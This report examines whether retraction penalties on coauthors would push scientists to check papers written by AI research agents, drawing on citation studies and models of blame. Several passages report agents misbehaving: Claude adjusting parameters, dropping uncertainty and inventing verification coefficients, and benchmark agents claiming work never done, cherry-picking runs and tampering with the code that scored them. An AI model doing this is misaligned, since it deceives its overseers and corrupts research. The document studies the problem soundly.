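# Do coauthor penalties make scientists check AI-generated research?

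## Coauthors, retractions and papers written by AI agents

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, the people who signed it tend to lose citations and sometimes careers, though some of them did nothing wrong. The spillover penalty is the loss of citations, standing or career prospects by people who were not at fault. It looks unfair, but a common defence is that it gives collaborators a reason to check one another's work. Scientists now also sign papers for which an AI system ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the text. It is unclear whether the defence applies to these papers, because the AI system has no career to lose and the scientist may never have looked at the data.

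### What authorship certifies

Many journals, in medicine and outside it, follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) on who counts as an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to its data and their interpretation
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
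- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work

The last condition is narrower than it sounds, because an accountable author only promises to see that any later questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the paper get investigated and resolved. An author should also know which coauthor is responsible for what and have "confidence in the integrity" of their contributions, but it is possible to have confidence in a colleague's data without ever opening the file. On a large team there may be little alternative, since the person who did the statistics and the person who proposed the hypothesis may not understand each other's work well. In its January update, ICMJE (2026) added a section on authors' access to data and expanded its guidance on AI.

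A coauthor who signs a paper certifies that they contributed to it, approved the text and will answer questions about it, but not that they checked it. Checking here means examining the data, code, logs, proofs or references behind a paper before signing it, not just reading the text carefully.

### What outsiders learn from a retraction

A retraction is a journal's public withdrawal of a published paper because of error or misconduct. *Amending the Scientific Record*, a guide from the publisher MDPI, quotes the definition used by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. It defines retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to findings they cannot rely on. The guide adds that the purpose is not to punish authors. Any loss to authors therefore comes from other people's reactions, when readers stop citing them or when employers and funders think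 less of them.

Outsiders usually cannot tell which author caused the fault. A byline doesn't show who did what, so some journals now print a list of contributions. A retraction notice could supply this information but often doesn't. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices give only the bare fact of the retraction, "if you even get that much information out of it". Older COPE advice, issued jointly with the UK Research Integrity Office as UKRIO's *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2010), told editors to mention when only some of the authors were to blame. But it also reported that most editors regard authorship as a joint responsibility and think it inappropriate for blameless authors to dissociate themselves from the retracted paper. Since outsiders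 have little to connect the fault to any one author, it is sensible for them to suspect everyone a little, but this harms the innocent coauthors.

### Research agents at the end of 2026

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of research (running experiments, analysing data, writing the paper) with little step-by-step human direction. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) uses a scale from stage 0, research without AI, to stage 3, fully independent AI researchers. It places today's systems at stage 2, where the AI has considerable autonomy but a human still supervises. When a research agent does most of the work on a paper, the supervising scientist is the human named as author.

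Under the ICMJE's authorship rules for journals, an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. General supervision of a research group is not enough to make someone an author either, so if an agent does nearly everything, nobody may qualify. Resnik and colleagues discuss this as the "no eligible authors" problem. They argue that humans should do more of the work, ideally from the start of the project, or otherwise by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment at the end.

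Papers of this kind are no longer rare. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sorted 160 statements in which authors described their use of AI. In 24, the AI had done research work largely on its own, such as running experiments or synthesising the literature, and in another 37 it had supplied ideas or analysis that the authors acted on. The number of agent-made papers in the sample could be higher, because many statements are vague. An author who reports that AI assisted "with writing this paper" may mean that it polished sentences or that it did most of the research.

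Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, gives the fullest account of such a paper in *Vibe physics*. He guided Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, through a calculation in the theory of particle collisions, using only text prompts and editing no files himself. The calculation was meant to correct a prediction at one point in a distribution where the standard approximations fail. Claude did the derivations, simulations, figures and manuscript, in more than 110 drafts, and the work took two weeks instead of the usual year. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a coauthor, but the preprint server's policy forbade it. The acknowledgments instead state that Claude performed all the calculations and that Schwartz is "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

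Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and other groups have handed over more of the work. For *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026), a study of stellar spectra, a team of agents wrote and tested the code, drew the figures and drafted the text. The human authors supplied the problem and the database, decided what to report and kept responsibility for the work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper on training neural networks that the conference ALIFE 2026 accepted for a main talk, after its human authors had verified and edited what the agents produced. The largest trial so far left out most of that human work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, and that the agents wrote 936 studies with code and data and reviewed one another's papers. Human operators chose topics and budgets and were supposed to leave the coding,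 debugging and editing to the agents.

AI agents can do most of the engineering for a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each, and asked the original authors to grade the resulting papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the graders unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers, largely for poor judgment. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in the study, and two papers are a very small sample.

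Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with the logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it. The exact figures are uncertain because the automated judge was itself GPT-6 Astra. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge, which passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

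### Errors that look right

Schwartz describes finding such failures in a paper he signed. An early draft seemed professional, with sensible equations and plots that matched expectations. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. For one figure, it had dropped a source of uncertainty because including it made the band look too wide, and had then smoothed the curve. The formula underlying the whole paper was wrong because Claude had carried it over unmodified from a different physical system. Schwartz did not notice at first, and it took him hours to establish that this was the problem. When he asked for verification, Claude produced documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

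About four in five of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced by hand in the same benchmark appeared in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. They also review evidence of selective reporting, including a case in which agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Little of the claimed improvement remained without that selection. Other work they cite found that agents tampered with the code that scored them when they had the opportunity, although cheating this blatant almost never turned up in the benchmark.

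A paper with any of these errors is still readable, and its numbers look plausible. In human research, polish and care tend to go together because both take time, so a supervisor can learn something from a rough draft. Schwartz remarks that a graduate student would never have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. An agent can polish a paper in almost no time, so the polish is poor evidence that the work was done carefully.

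### Why the penalty has to work through the signer

Fear of losing a job or a reputation if it were discovered might have stopped a junior colleague from smoothing that curve. In a human team, the threat of a retraction affects both the person tempted to cut corners and the coauthor who could catch them. When an agent does the work, the threat affects only the coauthor.

Resnik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. They argue that being responsible for something requires understanding one's duties and being motivated from within to act on them, and they see insufficient evidence that current agents do either. When a fuel pump fails, its owner repairs or replaces it rather than blaming it. They acknowledge that some philosophers set the bar for moral agency lower. But this dispute hardly matters for deterrence, because even an agent with perfect moral understanding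 would have no job or next grant to lose, and no earlier papers of its own whose citations could fall.

Retractions are a weak threat to the reputation of the company behind an agent. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like a serial number on a microscope, so that scientists could connect errors to particular systems. This could well help people choose between products, but it would put little pressure on developers. A single retraction barely affects the reputation of a popular model that people use for many other things, and journals sometimes take years to retract a paper, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model.

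The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no one is clearly responsible for an agent's errors. Resnik and colleagues would close this gap by holding the scientist responsible for anything the agent fabricates or plagiarises. They concede that this is harsh, since the head of a laboratory is not usually held fully responsible for a student's misconduct, but they think holding no one responsible would be indefensible.

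A scientist can be formally responsible for a paper and still have little to fear if it is false. Deterrence depends on the signer's exposure, which is what they would lose if the paper proved false, multiplied by the chance that someone discovers this and holds it against them. As a hypothetical example, a scientist who has a 1 in 50 chance of losing 200 citations has an exposure of four citations. That may be too little to make them spend an afternoon checking the logs.

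### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for expecting the penalty to work on agent-made papers goes like this:

1. Coauthors of retracted papers lose citations, standing or career prospects, even when they did nothing wrong.
2. The loss falls on the person in a position to check.
3. Fear of the loss makes people check.
4. A supervising scientist faces a comparable loss if an agent's paper proves false.
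5. Checking can find an agent's errors.

Conclusion: supervising scientists will check the papers that agents produce for them.

The argument depends on all five. A heavy penalty does little if it ruins junior coauthors while the senior scientist who could have demanded the data goes unpunished. It also does little if discovery is so rare that coauthors face little risk, or if a proper check takes more time than the agent saved. The claim that fear makes people check is probably the hardest to observe, because the published paper doesn't show when a coauthor looked through the data and found nothing wrong.

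The rival conclusion is that supervising scientists will rubber-stamp papers, signing them without any check that could have revealed the errors. They need not be lazy to do this. Resnik and colleagues open their article by imagining a day in the near future when an agent reports that it has collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, is very pleased with it, makes some revisions and has the agent submit it, but nobody opens the data. This scientist could truthfully declare that a human had reviewed the work, and most authors in the sample of 160 statements declare something similar.

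## What coauthors lose when a paper is retracted

The argument's first premise is that coauthors lose something when a journal retracts their paper, even if they did nothing wrong. To test this, researchers compare the coauthors with similar scientists who never had a paper retracted. They need the comparison because citations to most papers peak within a few years and then decline, and many people who sign a paper or two as students leave research even without a retraction. Some researchers count citations, while others look at how much the coauthors publish afterwards, or whether they publish at all.

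### How to measure a lost reputation

The usual method for citations is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in citations to an affected paper from before the retraction to after it, and subtracts the change over the same years for a similar, unaffected paper. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) gives the formula as

(Post_r − Pre_r) − (Post_m − Pre_m)

where r is the affected paper, m is its match, and Pre and Post are citations before and after the retraction. Suppose a coauthor's old paper drops from 10 citations a year to 7, and a similar paper by a stranger drops from 10 to 8. The coauthor's paper lost three citations, but two of them would probably have gone anyway, so the retraction cost it one. When both papers start from the same number, as here, the Pre terms cancel and the answer is just the gap afterwards.

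That paper applies the formula to the retracted papers themselves. Applying it to a coauthor's prior work, the papers they published before the retraction, is a better way to measure the change in their reputation. After a retraction, a scientist may lose a grant or spend a year answering an investigation, and their next papers may be worse as a result. Fewer citations to those new papers could reflect either worse work or a worse reputation. The text of an old paper is fixed, so if people cite it less than its match, their opinion of the author has probably changed.

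With thousands of papers, researchers do the subtraction in a regression. It gives each paper its own baseline, adjusts for the paper's age, and uses one coefficient to measure how citations to affected papers change after the retraction. Citations are counts, so the studies below use a Poisson model, in which a coefficient of −0.09 means that citations are multiplied by e^−0.09, or 0.914, a fall of 8.6%.

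The method assumes that the two papers would have followed parallel trends without the retraction. This assumption could be wrong if a retraction puts people off a whole topic, because a coauthor's older papers on the topic would then lose readers even if nobody thought worse of the coauthor.

### Citations to earlier papers

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, applied the method to 667 retracted papers from across the sciences. They followed 1,737 authors and 45,039 of their earlier papers, excluding anyone with more than one retraction. For each earlier paper, they searched for others from the same field and year with nearly the same citation history up to the retraction. They could choose from more than 26 million articles, so most matches were very close.

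After the retraction, the earlier papers received on average 6.9% fewer citations a year than the papers they were matched with. The gap grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% after five years or more. Papers published six to ten years before the retraction also received about 7% fewer citations.

All of these figures are for retractions where the authors did not report the error to the journal themselves. In the roughly 22% of retractions where they did, their earlier papers showed no significant loss. Lu and colleagues suggest that the scientific community may be rewarding honesty, or that self-reported errors may be more innocent.

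The contrast also makes it less likely that the authors' earlier papers lost citations because researchers abandoned the topic. Five or more years after retraction, the retracted papers had lost a similar share of their yearly citations whether the authors had reported the problem (86%) or not (82%). If researchers had been leaving the topic, the authors' earlier papers should have lost citations in both groups.

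The loss is modest in absolute terms. The average author had about 26 earlier papers, and after a retraction they did not report themselves, those papers together lost 2.4 citations a year, rising to 5.4 after five years. Even at 5.4 a year, losing the 200 citations in the earlier hypothetical example of exposure would take nearly four decades. A senior scientist with hundreds of papers could lose more, but only if the same percentage applied.

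Lu and colleagues also averaged over everyone on the byline, including whoever was at fault. An innocent coauthor may well lose less than 6.9%.

Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, avoided this problem by studying people who had not signed the bad paper. They started from 36 misconduct findings published between 1993 and 2008 by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research. They compared 856 scientists who had written other papers with the guilty person in the previous five years with 1,149 collaborators of scientists with similar grants. In the main models, the 856 received 8–9% fewer citations per paper after the finding than the comparison group did. The guilty scientists themselves lost between 26% and 48%, depending on the model, though the lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

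A penalty is hard to justify as an incentive to check when it falls on people who had no part in the paper and no reason to see its data. But this penalty suggests that innocent researchers have limited protection, even when an official report names the culprit.

This estimate is less secure than Lu and colleagues' because Hussinger and Pellens compared citations to different papers. They counted citations to whatever the collaborators published in each year, before and after the case. They point out that the collaborators kept publishing as much as before, so a slump in effort is unlikely, but the number of papers doesn't show how good they were. When Hussinger and Pellens instead counted citations by the year they were made, three of four models showed almost no loss. The fourth, which gave each scientist a separate baseline, showed a 9% loss. They also regard their figures as an upper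 limit, because scientists with prestigious federal grants are not typical.

The loss was larger for less-cited collaborators. The least-cited quarter lost 34%, the next quarter 20%, and the third quarter about 11%, though the statistical support for the third figure is weaker. The most-cited quarter had no significant loss. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2013) likewise report little citation penalty for eminent coauthors.

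### Careers that stop

Losing citations is less serious than losing a career. In *Costly Collaborations*, Mongeon and Larivière (2014) examined whether innocent coauthors kept publishing after a retraction. They studied 293 biomedical papers retracted between 1996 and 2006, 179 for fraud (including plagiarism) and 114 for error. They used retraction notices and web searches to identify those responsible and excluded them. If they could not identify the culprit in a fraud case, they excluded all of the paper's authors. This left 1,044 coauthors whom nobody had formally blamed. For comparison, they matched each retracted paper with another from the same journal issue that had the same number of authors, which gave them 1,862 controls.

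In the five years after a retraction for fraud, 27.6% of the innocent coauthors published nothing, compared with 20.3% after a retraction for error and 12.1% of the controls. (The article's count of controls does not fit the 12.1%, but its other sample sizes do.) Compared with the controls, about 15 more of every 100 innocent coauthors published nothing after a retraction for fraud, and about 8 more of every 100 coauthors after a retraction for error.

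These effects are much larger than losing a few citations a year, but a damaged reputation may not fully explain them. A doctoral student whose supervisor's laboratory closes after a scandal may leave research because the job is gone, even if everyone believes the student was innocent. Others may leave in disgust. These are all career losses, but a senior scientist with a permanent post would be less exposed to them. The controls are also fairly rough, since authors in the same journal issue may differ in age or job security.

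Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, used a far larger sample, 14,579 authors of 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Two of the three researchers had been through a retraction themselves, which they say inspired the study. Among authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before it. This is the study's best-known figure, and it is easy to misread as a share of all authors because it leaves out those still publishing in 2020.

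Even with the right denominator, the figure doesn't show how many careers retractions ended. Of the 45.9 percentage points, 16.9 come from authors who left in the year before the retraction, though they may have expected trouble. A student whose only paper was retracted a few months after publication would also be counted as leaving, even if they had always planned to go into industry. Authors within three years of their first publication were much more likely than others to leave around the time of a retraction.

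Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with scientists who had none. Each pair had the same gender and discipline, similarly ranked institutions, and similar records up to the year the later-retracted paper came out. The authors with a retraction stopped publishing earlier than their matches. In a separate model of all the authors with a retraction, those whose paper had already been retracted were nearly six times as likely to stop publishing in any given year as comparable authors whose retraction still lay ahead (coefficient about 1.74).

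We can therefore reasonably conclude that authors leave sooner after a retraction than similar authors without one. But Memon and colleagues did not separate authors who were at fault from those who were not, so their result cannot show how much sooner a blameless coauthor leaves. Mongeon and Larivière's study is older and smaller, but it is still better evidence on that question.

### The last author

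In biomedicine, the last author is usually the senior scientist who supervised the work. Of all the coauthors, the last author's role is the most like supervising a research agent, so last authors' losses matter more for this report than the average loss across all coauthors.

Mongeon and Larivière measured each person's papers per year relative to that person's own average, so a few very productive people don't dominate the result. The table shows the median change from the five years before the retraction to the five years after.

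| Position on the paper | Retracted for fraud | Retracted for error | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | −65.2% | −35.5% | 0% |
| Middle author | −50.0% | −44.2% | −25.0% |
| Last author | −46.7% | −23.5% | −17.4% |
| All authors | −50.0% | −39.2% | −18.3% |

When somebody else had committed fraud, the last author's output fell by 46.7%, compared with 17.4% for last authors in the control group. Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. After honest error, the last author's output fell by 23.5%, only six points more than for the controls. A gap this large would turn up about one time in ten even if error made no difference (p = 0.102). The result narrowly missed the lenient threshold of 0.1 that Mongeon and Larivière had set.

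Last authors may still lose something after an error, since that group included only 102 of them, too few to detect a moderate loss reliably. Of these, 11.8% published nothing in the next five years, compared with 5.0% of the controls, although that 11.8% is only 12 people. The later papers of those who kept publishing were, if anything, cited somewhat more than before, though this could be chance.

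Senior scientists also lose little in the newest estimate. In *Drivers and penalties of retraction*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared medical researchers at 20 leading Chinese hospitals who had a retraction with similar colleagues who did not. According to *A Call to Reform Unfair Retraction Practices That Disproportionately Penalize Early-Career Researchers* (2025), a letter to the journal about the study, early-career researchers lost citations, collaborators and chances to change jobs, while senior ones stayed productive and influential. Han, Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to lenient institutions, so the pattern may be weaker in other countries.

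But Han and colleagues contradict the older work on one point. In their data, retractions for scientific error hurt researchers more than retractions for misconduct. Mongeon and Larivière found the reverse. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* cites an earlier analysis that also found the reverse, with an author's other papers losing 10% of their citations after retractions in general and 20% after retractions for misconduct. On balance, the evidence still suggests that retractions for misconduct hurt researchers more, at least outside China, but the question is less settled than it looked ten years ago.

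### Is an agent's false result fraud or error?

If the older studies are right, how much a supervising scientist loses depends heavily on whether people see an agent's false result as misconduct or honest error. The Office of Research Integrity's definition of misconduct, as quoted by Hussinger and Pellens, includes making up results and leaving out data so that the record is inaccurate, but excludes honest error. Much of what agents get wrong would count as misconduct if a person did it, such as leaving the uncertainty out of Schwartz's figure or claiming to have done work they hadn't in Lee and colleagues' test. Other faults, such as copying a number from the wrong run, look more like honest error.

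A scientist who signs a paper containing AI-fabricated results may have believed them, and could fairly call it an honest error. That may not help much if readers react to the word "fabricated" in the retraction notice. The last authors in Mongeon and Larivière's fraud group had not fabricated anything, as far as anyone could establish, but they lost nearly half their output because a coauthor had.

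A retraction can also fall between fraud and honest error. *A Call to Reform Unfair Retraction Practices* proposes that journals sort retractions into three levels, with negligence in the middle for errors caused by carelessness or poor oversight without intent to deceive. This describes a scientist who never opened the agent's logs fairly well. The studies with usable numbers do not separate negligence from other errors, so nobody knows how much coauthors lose when a paper is retracted for negligence. Their data are also too old to include research agents. The most recent retractions in Memon and colleagues' sample date from 2015, and the other samples that distinguish fraud from error or innocent from guilty end earlier.

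For now, a retraction seems more likely to be labeled an error when a scientist discovers the agent's fault and reports it promptly. That scientist would resemble Lu and colleagues' self-reporting authors, whose earlier papers showed no measurable loss. The larger penalty is more plausible when an outsider discovers that the data never existed. A senior signer might therefore face anything from almost no loss to the loss of half their output.

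### Evidence that little changes

Some studies find no penalty. Sharma and Mukherjee (2023), in *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network*, compared 24,209 authors who had at least one retraction with about 2.1 million of their coauthors who had none. The authors with retractions had more collaborators on average, about 25 against 20, and their networks did not shrink over the years relative to those of the coauthors without retractions. The paper concludes that stigma rarely affects collaboration.

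Their design cannot really test whether scientists lose collaborators after a retraction. They grouped scientists by whether they had a retraction at any point in their careers, so a scientist with a 2010 retraction was already in the retraction group in the 1990s. Any drop in collaborators after 2010 would be mixed in with the years before it. Prolific scientists also have more collaborators and more papers that could be retracted, which may be why the retraction group had larger networks.

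Better-designed comparisons do give similar results, however. Mongeon and Larivière found no change in the number of authors, institutions or countries on the coauthors' later papers. Memon and colleagues matched 2,348 authors who kept publishing after a retraction to similar authors without one, and found that those with a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones. The collaborators they kept were on average less senior and less productive than those their matches kept. These findings cover only people who were still publishing, because someone who left research has no later collaborations to measure. It seems that a retraction pushes some people out of research, mostly junior ones, and that those who remain can usually still find collaborators.

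Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* reports a more pessimistic result from 2026. Studd and colleagues alerted journals to serious problems in 172 clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, and then tracked citations to those trials. The journals had retracted 23 of them, put some other warning on 79, and left 70 unmarked. Citations rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a trial carried a warning.

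Scientists may keep citing a retracted paper and still think less of the people who signed it. Studd and colleagues measured only whether people stop using a discredited result. Citations and reputation can change separately, since in Lu and colleagues' self-reported retractions, the retracted papers lost most of their citations and the authors' other papers lost none. Studd and colleagues' comparison with unmarked trials would also hide a loss of reputation, because Asemi's name is on all 172 trials. If readers had started to avoid everything he wrote, citations to marked and unmarked trials would have fallen together.

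The result is also unusual for retracted papers. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with as many matched ones. Citations of the retracted papers fell from about five a year to two, while those of the matched papers rose from four to five. Studd and colleagues think their finding generalises because the trials appeared in 65 journals. But journals took an average of five years to mark these trials. By then, citations were near their natural peak and other researchers had already built on the results.

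Such delays could also weaken the penalty on coauthors, since readers cannot penalize them for a retraction they have not heard of. Memon and colleagues found that 64% of the retracted papers in their sample never received any online attention. The more attention a retraction attracted, the sooner its authors stopped publishing compared with their matches.

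## Who in the team is blamed, and what changes when a member is an AI

The argument's second premise is that the loss falls on the person in a position to check. A professor can usually demand to see a postdoc's data, but a postdoc can rarely demand to see the professor's, so testing the premise requires knowing which of them loses citations, not just the average loss across coauthors. Two groups of economists have studied how a scientist's standing affects the loss, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions.

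### Eminent coauthors lose little

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, readers give most of the credit to the famous one, which he called the Matthew effect. Jin and colleagues studied how blame is divided when a team's paper is retracted. They looked at authors with a single retraction between 1993 and 2009, and kept only team papers whose authors had not reported the error themselves, because authors seem to suffer no penalty for errors they report. This left 276 retractions and 732 authors, with 12,290 earlier papers for which the economists found close matches. They measured each author's standing by number of papers, total citations and h-index, which is the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each.

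After the retraction, an author of average standing lost 10.8% of the yearly citations to their earlier work. Each additional standard deviation of h-index made the loss 2.9 percentage points smaller, and authors in the top tenth lost little or nothing. The most eminent member of a team also tended to avoid the loss, even if they were unknown outside the field, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

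Ordinary authors did worst when they had an eminent coauthor. Citations to their earlier papers fell about 15% more than citations to those of eminent authors who also had an eminent coauthor. When all of an ordinary author's coauthors were newcomers, with no earlier papers, the author's loss was 88% smaller than with no newcomers on the team. The newcomers may have borne the loss themselves, but citations to earlier papers can't show this, since newcomers had none.

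Jin and colleagues found little evidence that readers spare eminent authors because they design studies and leave the analysis, where most faults arise, to others. Adding each author's place in the author list to the regression barely changed the results, and the place itself made no detectable difference. They also looked at authors who were ordinary when the faulty paper came out but eminent by the time the journal retracted it. These authors lost little on two of the three measures of standing, although they had done an ordinary author's share of the work.

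Readers seem to assign blame based on each scientist's reputation when the news arrives, rather than on who was supervising. This weakens the premise, because the senior scientist who could have demanded the data often has the best reputation.

Reputation stops mattering once it is obvious who is to blame. Jin and colleagues also examined cases where several retracted papers had exactly one author in common, who was therefore the natural suspect. That author lost heavily in citations, however eminent, while citations to the coauthors' earlier work rose, perhaps, Jin and colleagues suggest, because the scandal drew attention to it. These cases are harder to date because the retractions often come out over several years. The result also seems to conflict with Hussinger and Pellens, who found that collaborators lost citations even after an official finding against somebody else, although they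 compared different papers before and after the case. A known culprit probably gives the coauthors' citations some protection, so coauthors could have good reason to blame an AI agent.

### When fame makes it worse

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found in *The career effects of scandal* that eminent scientists can lose more than others after a retraction. They compared 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a retraction with 759 who had published in the same journal issues. To separate damage to a scientist's reputation from damage to the topic, they left out earlier papers in the retracted paper's narrow subfield. Citations to the remaining papers fell by 10.7%.

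Citations fell by 17.6% after retractions for misconduct and by 8.2% after retractions for an honest mistake. Azoulay and colleagues then split the sample by status as well, counting the most-cited quarter of scientists as eminent. Eminent scientists in misconduct cases lost almost 20% of their citations, more than any other combination of status and cause. The groups are small, but it is fairly clear that eminent scientists lost more after misconduct than after a mistake. It is less clear that they lost more after misconduct than their less eminent peers did.

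Azoulay and colleagues disagree with Jin and colleagues partly because the two studies compared different people. Jin and colleagues compared coauthors of the same paper. Azoulay and colleagues mostly compared professors who had signed different papers, and excluded anyone who was a student or postdoc at the time. A famous professor could easily lose less than their own postdoc and still lose more than an obscure professor with a similar scandal at another university.

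The other part depends on how much a retraction reveals. Azoulay and colleagues assume that scientists are either reliable or unreliable, and that readers hold some belief p that a given scientist is reliable. Unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the belief becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If α is 1, both kinds of scientist have retractions equally often, so readers learn nothing from one. The larger α is, the more a retraction lowers readers' trust. The table applies the formula to a scientist whom readers trust almost completely and to one they are unsure about. The two values of α are among those Azoulay and colleagues plot, and the starting beliefs are illustrative.

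| Belief before the retraction | After a weak signal (α = 2) | After a strong signal (α = 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

After the weak signal, the trusted scientist loses 0.05 and the uncertain one loses 0.17, because readers put the trusted scientist's retraction down to bad luck. After the strong signal, the trusted scientist loses 0.52 and the uncertain one 0.46, because bad luck is no longer a believable excuse and the trusted scientist had more to lose. Bonatti makes the latter point in MIT News' *How retractions hurt scientists' credibility*.

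An honest mistake would then be a weak sign that a scientist is unreliable and misconduct a strong one, which fits both sets of results. But readers may not be right to treat misconduct this way. Eminent scientists in the sample had fewer retractions than others, but about the same proportion were due to misconduct. If misconduct were the better sign of an unreliable scientist, it should have made up a smaller share of the eminent group's retractions.

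Azoulay and colleagues offer several explanations. Readers may be mistaken, or they may hear more about famous people's scandals. Scientists may also be withholding citations as a punishment, which could discourage misconduct if the heads of laboratories can influence what their teams do. This last explanation is close to the defence of coauthor penalties that the argument relies on, but the data cannot distinguish it from scientists simply learning who is reliable.

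Senior scientists do at least seem to have something to fear from fraud in their own laboratories. Only 24 of the 376 faculty members were clearly blamed as individuals, and most of those blamed by name were students, postdocs or technicians outside the sample. The second premise is more plausible for fraud than for ordinary retractions, where it looks false or at best weak.

### A model of blame in a team

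Jin and colleagues model how readers might divide the blame, and the model can be extended to a team that includes an AI agent. In their model, each author is either careful or careless, and readers cannot see which. Careless authors make false contributions more often, and a single false contribution makes the whole paper false.

Suppose that careful authors err 1% of the time and careless ones 10%, and that readers think a certain scientist is careful with probability 0.80. These numbers are illustrative, like all the others in this model. If the scientist worked alone and the journal retracts the paper, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

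(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.29

The numerator is the chance that the scientist is careful and the paper is false. The denominator is the total chance that the paper is false, whether the scientist is careful or careless. Careless scientists are ten times as likely to produce a false paper, so a false paper sharply lowers the scientist's reputation.

Now add a coauthor who errs with probability q. The paper is true only if both contributions are true, so the chance that it is false is

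1 − (1 − 0.01)(1 − q) if the scientist is careful
1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − q) if the scientist is careless

If readers think the coauthor is careful with probability 0.95, then q is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 1.45%. The paper is false 2.4% of the time with a careful scientist and 11.3% of the time with a careless one. Because a careless scientist is now less than five times as likely to end up with a false paper, a retraction lowers readers' belief that the scientist is careful to 0.46. By the same calculation, their belief that the coauthor is careful falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so the better-known author loses much less.

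Jin and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A retraction never improves an author's reputation, and it does almost no damage if readers were already nearly certain that the author was careful. An author loses more when a coauthor has a better reputation, because readers are less likely to suspect the coauthor. This effect disappears for eminent authors. These results match their citation findings, including the protection that newcomers give. A coauthor whom readers think equally likely to be careless or careful would leave the scientist at 0.63.

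### An agent in the coauthor's place

Jin and colleagues did not consider AI agents, but an agent fits into the formula as a coauthor with a known error rate. Suppose the agent makes a false contribution 30% of the time. The paper is then false 30.7% of the time with a careful scientist and 37% of the time with a careless one. These figures are so close that readers learn very little from a retraction about whether the scientist was careful.

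| Who else contributed | Their chance of error | Belief that the scientist is careful, after the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.29 |
| Well-regarded human | 1.45% | 0.46 |
| Human newcomer | 5.5% | 0.63 |
| Research agent | 30% | 0.77 |

The scientist started at 0.80, so the retraction barely lowers that figure. Readers can easily attribute the false paper to the agent, which protects the scientist from blame in the same way that a newcomer protects an ordinary author, but to an extreme degree.

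An error rate of 30% isn't extreme by the standards of published tests. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. With an agent that bad, the belief would stay at 0.80 to two decimal places. Newer agents are better, which, oddly, makes a retraction count more against the signer in the model. With an agent that errs only 1% of the time, the belief would fall to 0.42.

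Most readers would object that this blames the scientist too little. In the model, the scientist and the agent are colleagues who each did a separate part of the work, and the scientist's part was probably fine. But if the agent did nearly everything, the scientist's main job was to supervise it.

### If the scientist's job is to catch errors

The model needs only a small change to reflect this. The agent still errs 30% of the time, but the scientist now only checks for the agent's errors. Suppose the catch rate, the chance that a check finds an existing error, is 90% for careful supervisors and 30% for careless ones. The chance that the agent errs and the supervisor misses it is then 3% for a careful supervisor (0.30 × 0.10) and 21% for a careless one (0.30 × 0.70). After a retraction, the belief that the scientist is careful falls from 0.80 to 0.36, almost as far as if the scientist had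 worked alone.

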